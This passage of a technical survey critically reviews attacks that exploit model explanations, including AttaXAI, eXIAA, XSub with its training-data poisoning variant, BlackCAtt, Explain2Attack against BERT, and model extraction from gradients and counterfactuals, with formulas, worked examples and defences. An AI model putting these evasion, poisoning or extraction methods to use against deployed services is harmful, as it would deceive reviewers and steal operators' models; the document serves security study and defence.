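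The same difficulty affects their ranking of explanation methods. They conclude that Gradient is the least robust method because the attack left the smallest map losses on it, and that Guided Backpropagation is the most robust because its losses were largest. But a method whose maps are concentrated in a few pixels will have larger losses for the same quality of match. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, so its maps may well be more concentrated than the others. The ranking also doesn't hold on Inception, where Guided Backpropagation was among the easiest methods to attack. Comparing each final loss with its starting loss would be fairer.

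### How visible the change is

AttaXAI's loss has no term for the distance between the altered photograph and the original, and the attack sets no limit ε on the change. Tamam and colleagues list similarity to the original as a goal and describe the change as usually unnoticeable.

Whether this is right depends on the scale of the image loss, which they also don't state. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared difference of 0.033 corresponds to a typical change of 0.18 per colour value, or about 46 of 255 levels, which anyone would see. But programs commonly divide the colour values of ImageNet photographs by about 0.23 to standardise them, and if Tamam and colleagues measured the loss after this step, the typical change is about 10 levels. This would still exceed the limit of 8 used for ADV2 and QuScore, which applies to the largest change, not the typical one. Dombrowski and colleagues,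 who had full access, kept the typical change to about 7 levels or less.

The image loss grows almost identically for all four combinations, roughly in proportion to the number of queries. Five times as many queries increase the squared distance only 3.3-fold. If the attack moved the photograph steadily in one direction, the increase would be about 25-fold. A random walk would produce roughly the observed pattern, so much of the visible change may be noise from the gradient estimates that does not help alter the map. Tamam and colleagues reduced the step size by 0.1% after every round, which complicates this comparison. Still, an attacker could probably remove some of the noise by adding an image-distance term to the loss.

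### Coarse, rounded and coloured maps

Tamam and colleagues took their maps directly from Captum, an open-source library that calculates explanations. A deployed service may return a small picture instead. They didn't test that case, but simple calculations give some idea of how much of the signal would remain.

Suppose the service rounds a 32 by 32 map to 256 levels of grey, and the brightest pixel is ten times the average. Rounding would change the map loss by about 0.1%. Late in the attack, the loss falls by only about 0.02% per 50 queries, so rounding could hide some of the progress. The attacker could compensate with larger random patterns or more queries. With only eight levels, all pixels below the average would fall into the lowest level, and most small changes would become invisible.

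Lowering the explanation map's resolution makes the attack harder in one way and easier in another. If the service averages a 224-pixel map down to 7 by 7 blocks, changes in neighbouring pixels partly cancel out, so each query gives the attacker less information. But if the reviewer sees the same 49 blocks, the attacker has only 49 numbers to match. Reducing the resolution protects the reviewer most if only the caller gets the coarse map and the reviewer keeps the detailed one.

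Colour is a weaker obstacle because heat maps usually use a standard palette, and an attacker who knows it can convert each colour back into a number. If the service lays the heat map over the photograph, the attacker can subtract the photograph, which they already have. The attacker loses more information if the service caps the brightest values or compresses the picture as a JPEG.

An operator can also make the map harder to manipulate. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend calculating the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus, with a β of around one, instead of ReLU. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images for every method they considered. It also made the maps more robust against attacks aimed directly at the smoothed version, and it needs only one pass through the network in each direction. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial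 attacks on heatmap explanations*, average the maps of several methods. They report that this works even if the attacker knows the weights and the methods, though Zhang and colleagues think such an attacker could include every interpreter in the loss. Both defences come from white-box research, and Tamam and colleagues did not test AttaXAI against either.

The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the maps. At 1,000 queries a day, 50,000 queries take 50 days. The responses for one 224-pixel photograph would contain about 2.5 billion map values, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The queries are also nearly identical photographs, which stateful detectors are designed to flag. Tamam and colleagues consider it realistic for a service to return a map with every query, and they cite reviews of explainable AI, mostly in medicine. Those reviews are evidence that people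 use explanations, but not that a hospital would return tens of thousands of raw maps to one caller.

### eXIAA's three phases

eXIAA dispenses with the search. Pesce and colleagues describe it as a one-step attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. They build the altered image in three phases.

In the first, the attacker sends the original photograph and notes the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest score. If the photograph shows a dog and the runner-up is "cat", the attacker looks through a collection of cat pictures for the one that the classifier labels "cat" with the most confidence. In the second phase, the attacker obtains this cat picture's explanation and selects the fraction k of its positively rated colour values that have the highest importance. In the third, the attacker blends these values into the dog photograph at the same positions:

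x′ᵢ = (1 − α) · xᵢ + α · cᵢ,

where xᵢ is a colour value of the dog photograph, cᵢ is the corresponding value of the cat picture, and α is the strength of the blend. All other values stay the same. With α = 0.03, a value of 120 in the dog photograph and 200 in the cat picture becomes 122.4. No value can move by more than 7.65 levels at this setting, so the change stays within the usual limit of 8. At α = 0.15, the highest setting tested, the change can reach 38 levels.

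The "one-step" attack takes more than one query because the attacker needs the classifier's score for every candidate to find the most confident cat picture. With 50 candidates, the attack takes 52 queries: one for the dog photograph, 50 for the candidates and one for the explanation. It takes 51 if the service returns explanations with all its answers. The attacker can store the candidates' scores and reuse them for other photographs with the same runner-up class.

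The attacker also needs suitable pictures. Pictures of cats and dogs are easy to find, but someone attacking a hospital's classifier would need scans of whichever disease the classifier ranks second. On CIFAR-10, Pesce and colleagues found that pictures from the runner-up class changed the map at least as much as pictures from any other class. Pictures with high confidence also worked better than those ranked 95th to 100th.

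eXIAA doesn't use the map of the photograph under attack, and it needs only the order of the importance values in the other image's map. Rounding should therefore harm it less than AttaXAI, except that many values would tie. The attack as described ranks every colour value separately, so if the service merges the channels into one map, the attacker would have to select whole pixels.

### eXIAA compared with random noise

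Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. The QuScore experiments did not include vision transformers. They explained the predictions with saliency maps (the absolute value of the input gradient), integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with an approximation of Shapley values. For each photograph, they tried the three images from the runner-up class that the classifier labeled with the highest confidence.

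They measure the change in the map as the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the sum of the original map's absolute values. They also report the change in confidence for the predicted class and the two photographs' SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity. Their baseline adds random Gaussian noise to the photographs.

The table shows the results for k = 20%. Each cell gives the change in the map, then the average change in confidence. The first two result columns use α = 0.03, and the last shows noise at a higher α, given in brackets.

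| Classifier and interpreter | eXIAA | Noise | Stronger noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, saliency | 56.4% / 1.47 | 45.7% / 0.62 | 58.3% / 1.30 (0.06) |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 52.1% / 1.41 | 45.6% / 0.62 | 63.0% / 1.31 (0.06) |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% / 1.45 | 41.9% / 0.62 | 58.1% / 1.30 (0.06) |
| ViT-B16, saliency | 57.7% / 0.93 | 30.3% / 0.29 | 60.9% / 1.08 (0.09) |
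| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 49.1% / 1.50 | 17.8% / 0.29 | 56.8% / 1.42 (0.12) |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% / 1.44 | 41.1% / 0.29 | 99.3% / 1.42 (0.12) |

At the same α, eXIAA changes ViT-B16's explanation map at least about twice as much as noise does, so Pesce and colleagues' conclusion that it clearly outperforms noise holds for that model. On ResNet-18, its advantage is only 7 to 11 percentage points, because noise alone already changes almost half of the map. With k = 1%, noise changed ResNet-18's integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than eXIAA did at every α.

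Using the same α also favours eXIAA, which changes the photograph and the prediction more than noise does at that setting. The last column compares the two at a similar change in confidence. There, noise does better in five of the six rows, changing the map more and the confidence less, and the two are about level for saliency maps on ViT-B16. Stronger noise may be easier to see, so eXIAA could still be harder to notice for a given change in the map. Pesce and colleagues would need to compare the map changes at equal SSIM to establish this.

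Some of the measured percentage change in the maps may be invisible to a reviewer. If every value in a map doubled, the measured change would be 100%, but a display that scales the brightest pixel to white would show the same heat map. Pesce and colleagues also do not report how often the label changed. The average change in confidence was mostly below 5%, which suggests that few labels changed, but photographs close to the decision boundary could be exceptions.

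It is also unclear how much the explanation contributes to eXIAA. Pesce and colleagues found that the map changes more as k rises, with the largest change usually at k = 80%. At that setting the attacker injects most of the cat picture's positively rated values, so the ranking makes little difference to which ones go in. A matched baseline would blend in the same number of randomly chosen values from the same cat picture. If this worked nearly as well, the attack would need only scores.

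### Comparing the two attacks

eXIAA's 52 queries look like a huge improvement on AttaXAI's 50,000, but the two attackers want different things. An eXIAA attacker accepts any disturbance of the map and can't choose what the reviewer sees instead. This is enough to make an explanation useless, and a careful reviewer might notice that it makes no sense. An AttaXAI attacker wants a particular false explanation, such as a map that highlights a harmless region, which requires feedback on the map throughout the search.

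Pesce and colleagues compared eXIAA only with noise. A direct comparison with AttaXAI would have AttaXAI move away from the original map instead of toward a target map, and would give both attacks about 50 queries and the same limit on changes to each colour value. AttaXAI could then take only about one step, because each gradient estimate uses many queries, and eXIAA might well do better. With more queries the result could reverse, because AttaXAI can keep correcting the image while eXIAA stops after a single blend.

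## Using an explanation to choose what to change

AttaXAI and eXIAA change the explanation without changing the label. An attacker can also use an explanation to change the label, by finding which parts of the input support the current class and altering them. *XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) presents one such attack, XSub, which needs only a small, fixed number of queries per photograph. Other attackers ignore the service's explanation and make their own. If their explanations work as well, an operator gains little by withholding its own.

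| Item | XSub |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | Any wrong label |
| 2. Model knowledge | None |
| 3. Prediction output | The label |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | An importance value for every pixel, for the photograph and for several images of another class (path P1) |
| 5. Auxiliary data | The photograph, and labelled images from other classes |
| 6. Query budget | One explanation per photograph, plus one per image from the other class, which the attacker can reuse |
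| 7. Permitted change | K pixels, with no limit on how far each one moves |

### How XSub builds the altered image

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a dog to lose its label. The service returns the label and a SHAP value for each pixel. The attacker picks another class at random, say "cat", requests explanations for several cat pictures, and keeps the picture that contains the single highest importance value. Vu and colleagues call this picture the golden sample. The attacker then replaces the K most important pixels of the dog photograph with the K most important pixels of the cat picture, in order of rank:

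x′ = x − α · δ_x + β · δ_G.

Here δ_x holds the dog photograph's top K pixels and is zero everywhere else, and δ_G holds the cat pixels that replace them. Setting α = β = 1 gives a plain swap, and larger values exaggerate the change.

The number of queries is constant because the attack involves no trial and error. Once the attacker has stored a golden sample for each class, they need only one request to get the explanation for a new photograph. They then submit the altered image without testing it first.

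The attack needs a detailed explanation. A Grad-CAM map with 49 independent values can't single out one pixel. If the service scaled every map so that its brightest pixel had the value 1, all the cat pictures would tie, and the attacker couldn't choose a golden sample. The attacker also couldn't have produced these particular explanations from outside the service, because Vu and colleagues used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP that works back through a neural network's layers.

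### Success rates and impossible colours

Vu and colleagues tested XSub on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, replacing a single pixel changed the label of 10.30% of the images with α = 1 and up to 79.62% with α = 100. Replacing 90 pixels, with α = 1 and β = 3, changed the label of 96.01%. However, 90 pixels are almost 9% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the researchers write that the changes become visible from about 30 pixels.

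The 79.62% figure is a doubtful measure of the threat. Suppose the dog pixel has a colour value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the cat pixel has 0.8. With α = 100 and β = 1, the new value is 0.5 − 50 + 0.8 = −48.7. Ordinary image files can't store this value, and saving the picture would turn it into 0. Vu and colleagues mention no step that brings the values back into range. If they didn't use one, their highest rates apply only to a service that accepts raw numbers without checking them. The missing step would also explain why the printed images look almost unchanged, since a printed picture can't show a value of −48.7 either. For a service that accepts image files, the 10.30% from the mildest setting is probably the better guide.

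The only rival attack that Vu and colleagues compare with XSub is EG-Booster, which Amich and Eshete (2021) designed to improve the output of existing attacks. EG-Booster uses a feature explanation to add changes that are likely to matter and leave out those that aren't, and it checks the results with further queries. Vu and colleagues report a success rate of 28.87% for it against black-box models, a figure they appear to have taken from the earlier paper without rerunning the attack. A more useful baseline would apply XSub's change to a randomly chosen pixel. A pixel 50 times outside the normal range might change the label wherever it is, in which case the explanation would contribute nothing.

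*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) comes closer to a matched baseline because it reports results for the same models with and without guidance from explanations. Guidance reduced the models' accuracy under attack by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. On one dataset with yes-or-no features, the accuracy of four out of five models fell to zero. The paper attributes this to the attacker being able to skip features that counted against the current class and flip only those that supported it, each with a single change. Explanations may therefore help attackers more with yes-or-no features than with photographs, where each of thousands of pixels has many possible values.

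Vu and colleagues also tested Beatrix, a defence that looks for unusual patterns in the network's internal activations. It detected 9% to 12% of the one-pixel images with β = 10 and 49% to 56% with β = 100. They list no detection rate for α = 100, the setting with the highest success rate.

### The version that poisons the training data

Vu and colleagues also describe a backdoor version of XSub, in which the attacker can add images to the training data. This is a different threat model, since an ordinary customer of a prediction service cannot influence training. The backdoor version is realistic only where the operator trains on data that outsiders submit.

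To poison the training data, the attacker applies the XSub change to 10% of the training images (5,000 for CIFAR-10). After the classifier has trained on them, the attacker makes the same kind of change to the images that the classifier should mislabel. Access to the training data gave the attacker no advantage in these tests. The success rate was 75.54% on CIFAR-10 and 75.31% on Imagenette, four to five points lower than without the poisoning. The classifier's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 82% to 74% on CIFAR-10, which the operator might notice.

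### Explanations made by querying the target

In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) attack object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find in an image. Their attack, BlackCAtt, needs no explanation from the service because the attacker runs ReX, an interpreter that uses only the detector's outputs. ReX covers parts of the image, sends the result to the detector and records whether the detector still finds the object. It uses many such queries to rank the pixels and extract a minimal sufficient pixel set, a small set that produces the same detection when all other pixels are masked.

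In tests on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, 62% of these sets extended beyond the detector's box, so an attacker could not guess them simply by looking for the dog. Changing only the pixels outside the box sometimes made the detection disappear.

In the first setting, the attacker sees the label and the position of the box but no confidence score. BlackCAtt adds noise to the pixel set, varying the strength and the selection of pixels in search of the smallest change that works. At a fixed limit on the perceived difference, the attack made YOLO, a widely used detector, miss the object in roughly 30% of the images. Noise around the edge of the box did so in 10%, and noise over the whole image in 0.3%. The comparison does not list the number of queries, but BlackCAtt probably tries more variants per image than the noise attacks, so some of its advantage may come from the additional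 attempts.

If the service also returns confidence scores, the attacker can run established query attacks and confine them to the pixel set. Confining SquareAttack in this way reduced the share of changed pixels from 0.987 to 0.072 when the goal was to remove a detection. The table shows the results on YOLO for SquareAttack and for Sparse-RS, an attack that changes only a few pixels. Each cell gives the figure without the pixel set, then with it.

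| Goal | SquareAttack, success | Sparse-RS, success | Sparse-RS, mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a detection | 27.7% / 24.0% | 76.9% / 64.1% | 432 / 268 |
| Change its label | 5.4% / 1.3% | 5.6% / 3.2% | 930 / 641 |
| Add a false detection | 79.2% / 70.4% | 88.2% / 73.7% | 104 / 173 |

The explanation made the attacks less successful in all six comparisons, though Navaratnarajah and colleagues reasonably describe SquareAttack's change from 27.7% to 24.0% as similar performance. The fall from 0.987 to 0.072 is also less impressive than it looks, because an attacker restricted to a small set of pixels necessarily alters few. To show that the explanation matters, the researchers would have to compare these results with SquareAttack confined to a random area of the same size, for example within the box.

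Sparse-RS gives better evidence. It changed 0.5% of the pixels with or without the set, but when it was removing a detection, using the set reduced the perceived difference from 0.241 to 0.065. Knowing where to make the changes therefore made them harder to see.

The mean numbers of queries leave out the roughly 2,125 model calls per image needed to find the pixel set. With these included, removing a detection with Sparse-RS takes about 2,400 queries instead of 432. An attacker who pursues all three goals on the same photograph can reuse the set, but finding it still adds about 700 queries per goal. When scores are available, using an explanation the attacker makes thus leads to a less visible change, but it takes more queries and succeeds somewhat less often.

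### Explanations taken from another model

An attacker with a source model can obtain an explanation from it without querying the target. In the ECLIPSE tests by Panebianco and colleagues, the Grad-CAM map came from a DenseNet and the target was a ResNet. The attacker first tests colour values all over the photograph, then gradually narrows the search to the brightest parts of the map. The search returns to the whole image when the remaining area becomes too small or the attacker has tested most of it.

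The map lowered the median number of queries by only 18%, and this may be partly due to chance. The number of queries varied widely between photographs, with an interquartile range of more than 11,000. If each median comes from a different set of 150 photographs, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1,300 queries, and the measured difference was 1,755. Testing both versions on the same photographs would reduce the error. The map also seemed to make the images harder for a program to detect, as the detector's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.50. More than 60% of survey participants saw no difference between images made with and without the map.

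*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to text. The attacker replaces words with synonyms to make a classifier label a negative film review as positive, and needs to know which words to replace first. TextFooler, an earlier attack, ranks the words by querying the target about them one at a time. The attacker thus builds their own explanation, which takes about one query per word. Explain2Attack instead trains a model on similar texts, such as Yelp reviews of businesses, to predict which words matter. Both attacks then go through the words in order of importance, trying synonyms and checking the target's scores.

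Explain2Attack needed fewer queries than TextFooler in seven of the eight tests, with similar success rates. The reduction was largest for long reviews. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 215 words, Explain2Attack used 874 queries against the language model BERT, while TextFooler used 981. On MR, whose reviews average 20 words, it needed no fewer queries than TextFooler against BERT.

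If TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words, subtracting the average review length from its total query count gives a rough estimate of how many queries it uses for replacing words. Explain2Attack uses all its queries for replacing words.

| Target and reviews | TextFooler, total | TextFooler, replacement only | Explain2Attack, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, IMDB | 981 | 766 | 874 |
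| WordCNN, IMDB | 444 | 229 | 405 |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 500 | 285 | 441 |
| WordCNN, Amazon films | 379 | 279 | 349 |
| WordLSTM, Amazon films | 393 | 293 | 369 |
| BERT, MR | 182 | 162 | 184 |

Ranking words with the other model takes no queries to the target, but the ranking is worse. The attacker then needs more queries to find replacements that work, and has to replace more words (an average of 9.1 instead of 5.8 for WordCNN on IMDB). The results may also overstate how well Explain2Attack works, because Hossam and colleagues report only the best training collection for each target, while a real attacker would have to choose one in advance.

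### Whether withholding the explanation helps

The text results give a rough estimate of how many queries a released explanation would save an attacker. If the service returned a list of important words with its first answer, and the list was as good as TextFooler's own ranking, the attacker would need queries only for replacing words. Against WordCNN on IMDB, that is about 230 queries, compared with 405 for an attacker who uses another model's explanation and 444 for one who queries the target to rank the words. Withholding the list would therefore nearly double the number of queries needed against WordCNN, but would raise it by only 14% to 28% against BERT on the same reviews.

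Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, report a much larger effect for photographs. In their attacks, the service returns an explanation with each prediction, and a gradient-based explanation reduced the number of queries tenfold at the same success rate. They adapt the method to the type of explanation. If the map shows only absolute values, the attacker uses it to shape the random patterns in the gradient estimator of Ilyas and colleagues, so that important pixels change more than unimportant ones:

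u′ = √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · |e| ⊙ u,

where u is the random pattern, |e| is the map, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and λ sets how little the attacker relies on the map. If the explanation is signed but differs from the gradient, the attacker trains a source model to reproduce both the target's predictions and its explanations.

A tenfold saving in queries is hard to achieve with a map that shows only which pixels matter. The accuracy of the gradient estimate depends on the number of queries divided by the number of colour values the attacker is testing. If a map picks out a quarter of the pixels that account for three quarters of the squared gradient, the attacker needs about a third of the queries for the same accuracy. A tenfold saving would require a map that captures, for example, 90% of the squared gradient in 9% of the pixels. Another network's Grad-CAM map is unlikely to be that precise,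 which may be why it helped ECLIPSE so little.

The tenfold saving and ECLIPSE's 18% come from different attacks, maps and limits on the change, so they don't show that released explanations are far more useful than self-made ones. None of the experiments with XSub, BlackCAtt, ECLIPSE and Explain2Attack compares a released explanation with a self-made one under the same query budget. The closest evidence comes from model extraction. Oksuz and colleagues report that XaMEA, an attack on image classifiers, kept part of its advantage when the attacker had to derive the explanations. However, copying a model is a different task, and "part" leaves open how much the operator gained by withholding the explanations.

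Researchers could settle the question for evasion attacks by running the same attack with no explanation, with an explanation the attacker makes, and with the one the classifier returns. All three runs would use the same photographs and the same limit on how much the attack can change them. Any queries used to make an explanation would have to count towards the attack's query limit.

Without such a comparison, an operator can't rely on withholding explanations to prevent evasion. Withholding them does nothing against an attacker with a good source model, and an attacker who can send thousands of queries can build an explanation from the target's answers. Withholding explanations matters more if the operator also limits queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, finding BlackCAtt's pixel set for one photograph would take more than two days, while an XSub attacker can get an explanation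 in one request from a service that releases them.

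## When the explanation is a gradient or a counterfactual

A caller who receives signed input gradients, or counterfactuals close to the decision boundary, can use them to copy the model and then study the copy with full access, even if the operator keeps every parameter secret. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs models from gradients. *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) studies an attacker who receives gradients but has no suitable images to send. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) studies a service that returns counterfactuals.

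| Item | Gradient matching (Milli) | MEGEX | Counterfactual training (Aïvodji) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | An equally accurate copy | An equally accurate copy | A copy that agrees with the target |
| 2. Model knowledge | No parameters; the architecture in the main tests | No parameters; a related architecture in most tests | No parameters; the architecture in some tests |
| 3. Prediction output | The model's output for each query | The probability of every class | The label of the record and of its counterfactual |
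| 4. Explanation acquisition | The input gradient for each query (path P1) | The input gradient of every class for each query (path P1) | One or more counterfactuals for each query (path P1) |
| 5. Auxiliary data | Up to 10,000 unlabelled images, or none | None | How each feature is distributed, or less |
| 6. Query budget | 1 to 10,000, chosen at random | Millions; later queries depend on earlier answers | 1,000 in the best-known result |
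| 7. Permitted change | No closeness limit | No closeness limit | No closeness limit |

### A model with three weights

Suppose the target computes the score f(x) = w · x + b from three features, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.3, and returns label 1 if the score is above zero. The attacker knows that the model is linear but not the values of w or b.

With scores alone, the attacker needs four queries, because each score provides one equation and there are four unknowns. The input (0, 0, 0) returns 0.3, which is b. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return 2.3, −0.7 and 0.8, and subtracting 0.3 from each gives the weights.

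If the service also returns the signed gradient, one request is enough to recover w and b. The gradient of a linear score is w at every input, and the score in the same response gives b. Converting the score into a probability doesn't help the operator much. With the usual conversion, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p)w, and Milli and colleagues point out that the attacker can divide by p(1 − p) because the service also returns p. At (0, 0, 0), for example, p is about 0.574 and the gradient is (0.489, −0.245, 0.122). Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p), which is about 0.245, gives the weights.

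A map of absolute values (2, 1, 0.5) leaves eight possible sign patterns for the weights. The attacker can tell them apart with two requests, one for (0, 0, 0) and one for (1, 1, 1). The scores are 0.3 and 1.8, so the signed weights must sum to 1.5. The eight patterns sum to ±3.5, ±2.5, ±1.5 and ±0.5, and only (2, −1, 0.5) gives +1.5. The attacker can therefore recover the whole model from two requests that return a score and a map.

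This works because all eight sums differ. If the map were (2, 1, 1), the patterns (2, −1, 1) and (2, 1, −1) would both add up to 2. The attacker could then send (1, 1, 4) instead of (1, 1, 1). The features would contribute 2, 1 and 4 to the score, up to sign, and every pattern would again have a different sum. With many features, the precision of the scores limits the attack. An image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sign patterns, and a score with 53 bits of precision can determine at most about 53 signs. The attacker would need at least 15 scores, and many more if the service rounded them to two decimals.

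Few commercial services return raw gradients, but exact SHAP values can reveal just as much about a linear model. If the features are independent, each SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

### Recovering a neural network from its gradients

Milli and colleagues extended the argument to a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units,

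f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0),

where Aᵢ holds the input weights of unit i and wᵢ its output weight. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. Between these boundaries the score is linear and the gradient is constant. When the input crosses the boundary of unit i, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ, so the size of the jump reveals that unit's weights up to a sign.

The attacker searches along a random line for the jumps in the gradient. They compare the gradients at the ends and midpoint of an interval, keep a half in which the gradient changes, and repeat until the interval is so short that it almost certainly contains only one boundary. The difference between the gradients at its ends gives one unit. After h such searches, the attacker sends another 2h queries and solves linear equations for the missing signs.

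With high probability, this uses O(h log h) queries to recover a network that gives the same output as the target for every input. The proof assumes that the service returns exact gradients and scores and that the weight vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than input values. The search also requires inputs that differ by tiny amounts, and a service that accepts only ordinary image files would round those differences away.

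The network has dh + h parameters for inputs with d values. A gradient supplies about d numbers, so any method needs at least about h gradient queries. A score supplies only one number, and an attacker who sees only scores needs Ω(dh) queries, or at least a constant multiple of dh. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the network has 78,500 parameters. If each search takes 40 halvings, the gradient attack needs about 4,000 queries for the searches, while an attacker without gradients needs on the order of 78,500. Oksuz and colleagues describe the Ω(dh) bound as a bound on label queries, but each query in the theorem returns f(x), which is a score. A service that returned only the predicted class would give the attacker even less information.

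For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method that has no guarantee. They trained a copy f̂ to match both the outputs and the gradients of the target f, adding the term ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² to the training loss. Their baseline attacker trained its copy on the outputs alone. This baseline is nearly matched, because both attackers drew their queries from the same images and used the same architecture for the copy.

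On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, the same type of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. Gradients helped less with deeper networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, they reduced the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy about tenfold.

Gradients let an attacker make fewer requests, but the attacker still receives a similar amount of data. Ten gradients of one class score for a 784-pixel image contain 7,840 numbers, and 1,000 responses of ten class probabilities contain 10,000. An operator who limits customers to a fixed number of requests would therefore badly underestimate how much a gradient endpoint reveals.

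Milli and colleagues also tested attackers who know less. When the attacker sent random noise instead of images of digits, the copy of the convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries without gradients. Guessing the wrong architecture mattered more. Gradients still cut the number of queries about tenfold when the attacker copied a ResNet-18 with a VGG11, but they helped very little when the attacker copied a VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

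### MEGEX and processed gradients

Random noise is a poor substitute for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best copy trained on noise in these tests reached only about 50% accuracy. MEGEX instead trains a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into images that the attacker sends to the target. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the target and the copy disagree as much as possible, and trains the copy to agree with the target on them.

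The attacker needs the target's input gradient to improve the generator. An earlier attack, data-free model extraction (DFME), estimates this gradient from additional score queries. If the service returns the gradient as an explanation, the attacker can skip the estimation and train the generator exactly as an attacker with white-box access would.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, DFME produced a copy with 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries. MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries, and 91.61% after 20 million. The eightfold reduction is substantial, but 2.5 million queries would still take almost seven years at 1,000 a day. The attacker also receives more than a typical explanation in each response. Miura and colleagues define the explanation as the gradient of every class score, which is 30,720 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Many services explain only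 the predicted class, so the attack Miura and colleagues describe wouldn't work on them without changes.

Services also tend to process gradients to make them easier to read. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy versions of the image. Miura and colleagues tested whether MEGEX still works with SmoothGrad and with integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, the copied model's accuracy fell to about 60% when SmoothGrad used 25 noisy versions, and to about 40% when it used one or ten or when the service returned integrated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier dataset of clothing images, SmoothGrad worked about as well as the raw gradient, but integrated gradients did not. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, random images were as effective as any of the attacks, so those results don't show how the type of explanation affects the attack.

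Miura and colleagues suggest that making explanations clearer for people may remove information that attackers need. That may be true, but the results of 40% and 60% overstate the operator's protection. DFME reached 81% without any explanation, so an attacker who saw that the processed gradients were hurting the attack would ignore them and use the scores.

The result for integrated gradients may also understate the threat. Miura and colleagues tried to recover the raw gradient by requesting explanations for an image x and a slightly scaled version, (1 + α)x, then dividing the difference between them by α. With a black baseline image, this approximates the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, and their formula doesn't divide the pixel values out. They also set α to 10⁻⁸. Single-precision arithmetic, the default in most machine learning software, rounds 1 + 10⁻⁸ to 1, so if they used it,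 both requests returned the same explanation. Miura and colleagues attribute the result to the depth of the network, which they say makes the regions where the score is linear too small for this method. Whichever explanation is right, a better-designed attack might recover more.

In the tests by Milli and colleagues, SmoothGrad made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The two attacks use the gradient differently, which probably explains why the results differ. Milli and colleagues' attacker already has real images and uses the gradient as an additional target for training the copy, so a smoothed gradient still provides rough information about how the model behaves. The MEGEX attacker needs the gradient to decide what to send next, so errors in it spoil all the later queries.

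### Counterfactuals mark the boundary

The nearest counterfactual can reveal as much as a gradient, even though it contains no derivatives. In the model with three weights, the input (0, 0, 0) has label 1. The nearest point on the boundary, measured in a straight line, is about (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029), and the service returns a counterfactual just beyond it. The differences from the original input are in the proportion 2 : −1 : 0.5, so the attacker learns the weights up to a common factor. The counterfactual also shows where the boundary lies, so the attacker can predict the label of every other input after one request, without seeing a score.

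Real services often return counterfactuals that change as few features as possible, because these are easier to act on. For the same input, the service might return (−0.15, 0, 0), which changes only the first feature. This gives the attacker one point on the boundary, and three such points from different inputs determine the plane, provided they don't lie on a line. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows how to choose the queries for linear classifiers in general. According to Oksuz and colleagues, its method recovers the exact parameters from a small number of queries if the service always returns exact counterfactuals.

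For nonlinear models, Aïvodji and colleagues train a copy on the records they sent and the counterfactuals they got back. Each request yields at least two labelled examples, including one close to the decision boundary, about which an ordinary record gives little information. Oksuz and colleagues report that on Adult, a collection of census records often used to predict income, the copy agreed with the target on about 93% of new records after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how each feature was distributed, but not how the features were related. Roughly three quarters of the people in Adult belong to the lower income class, so always predicting that class would already give fairly high agreement.

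Aïvodji and colleagues' attack could do better than a conventional attack that used no counterfactuals but had eight times as many labels. It did so without any knowledge of the data distribution, which the conventional attacker knew in full. The copies improved further when the service returned several different counterfactuals for each record, which is also what an applicant would want.

Counterfactuals for rejected applicants all lie just on the approved side of the boundary, while the original records may be far from it on the other side. A copy trained on both can easily put its boundary too close to the rejected records. DualCF, a later attack, corrects for this by also asking the service for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives the attacker points close to the boundary on both sides.

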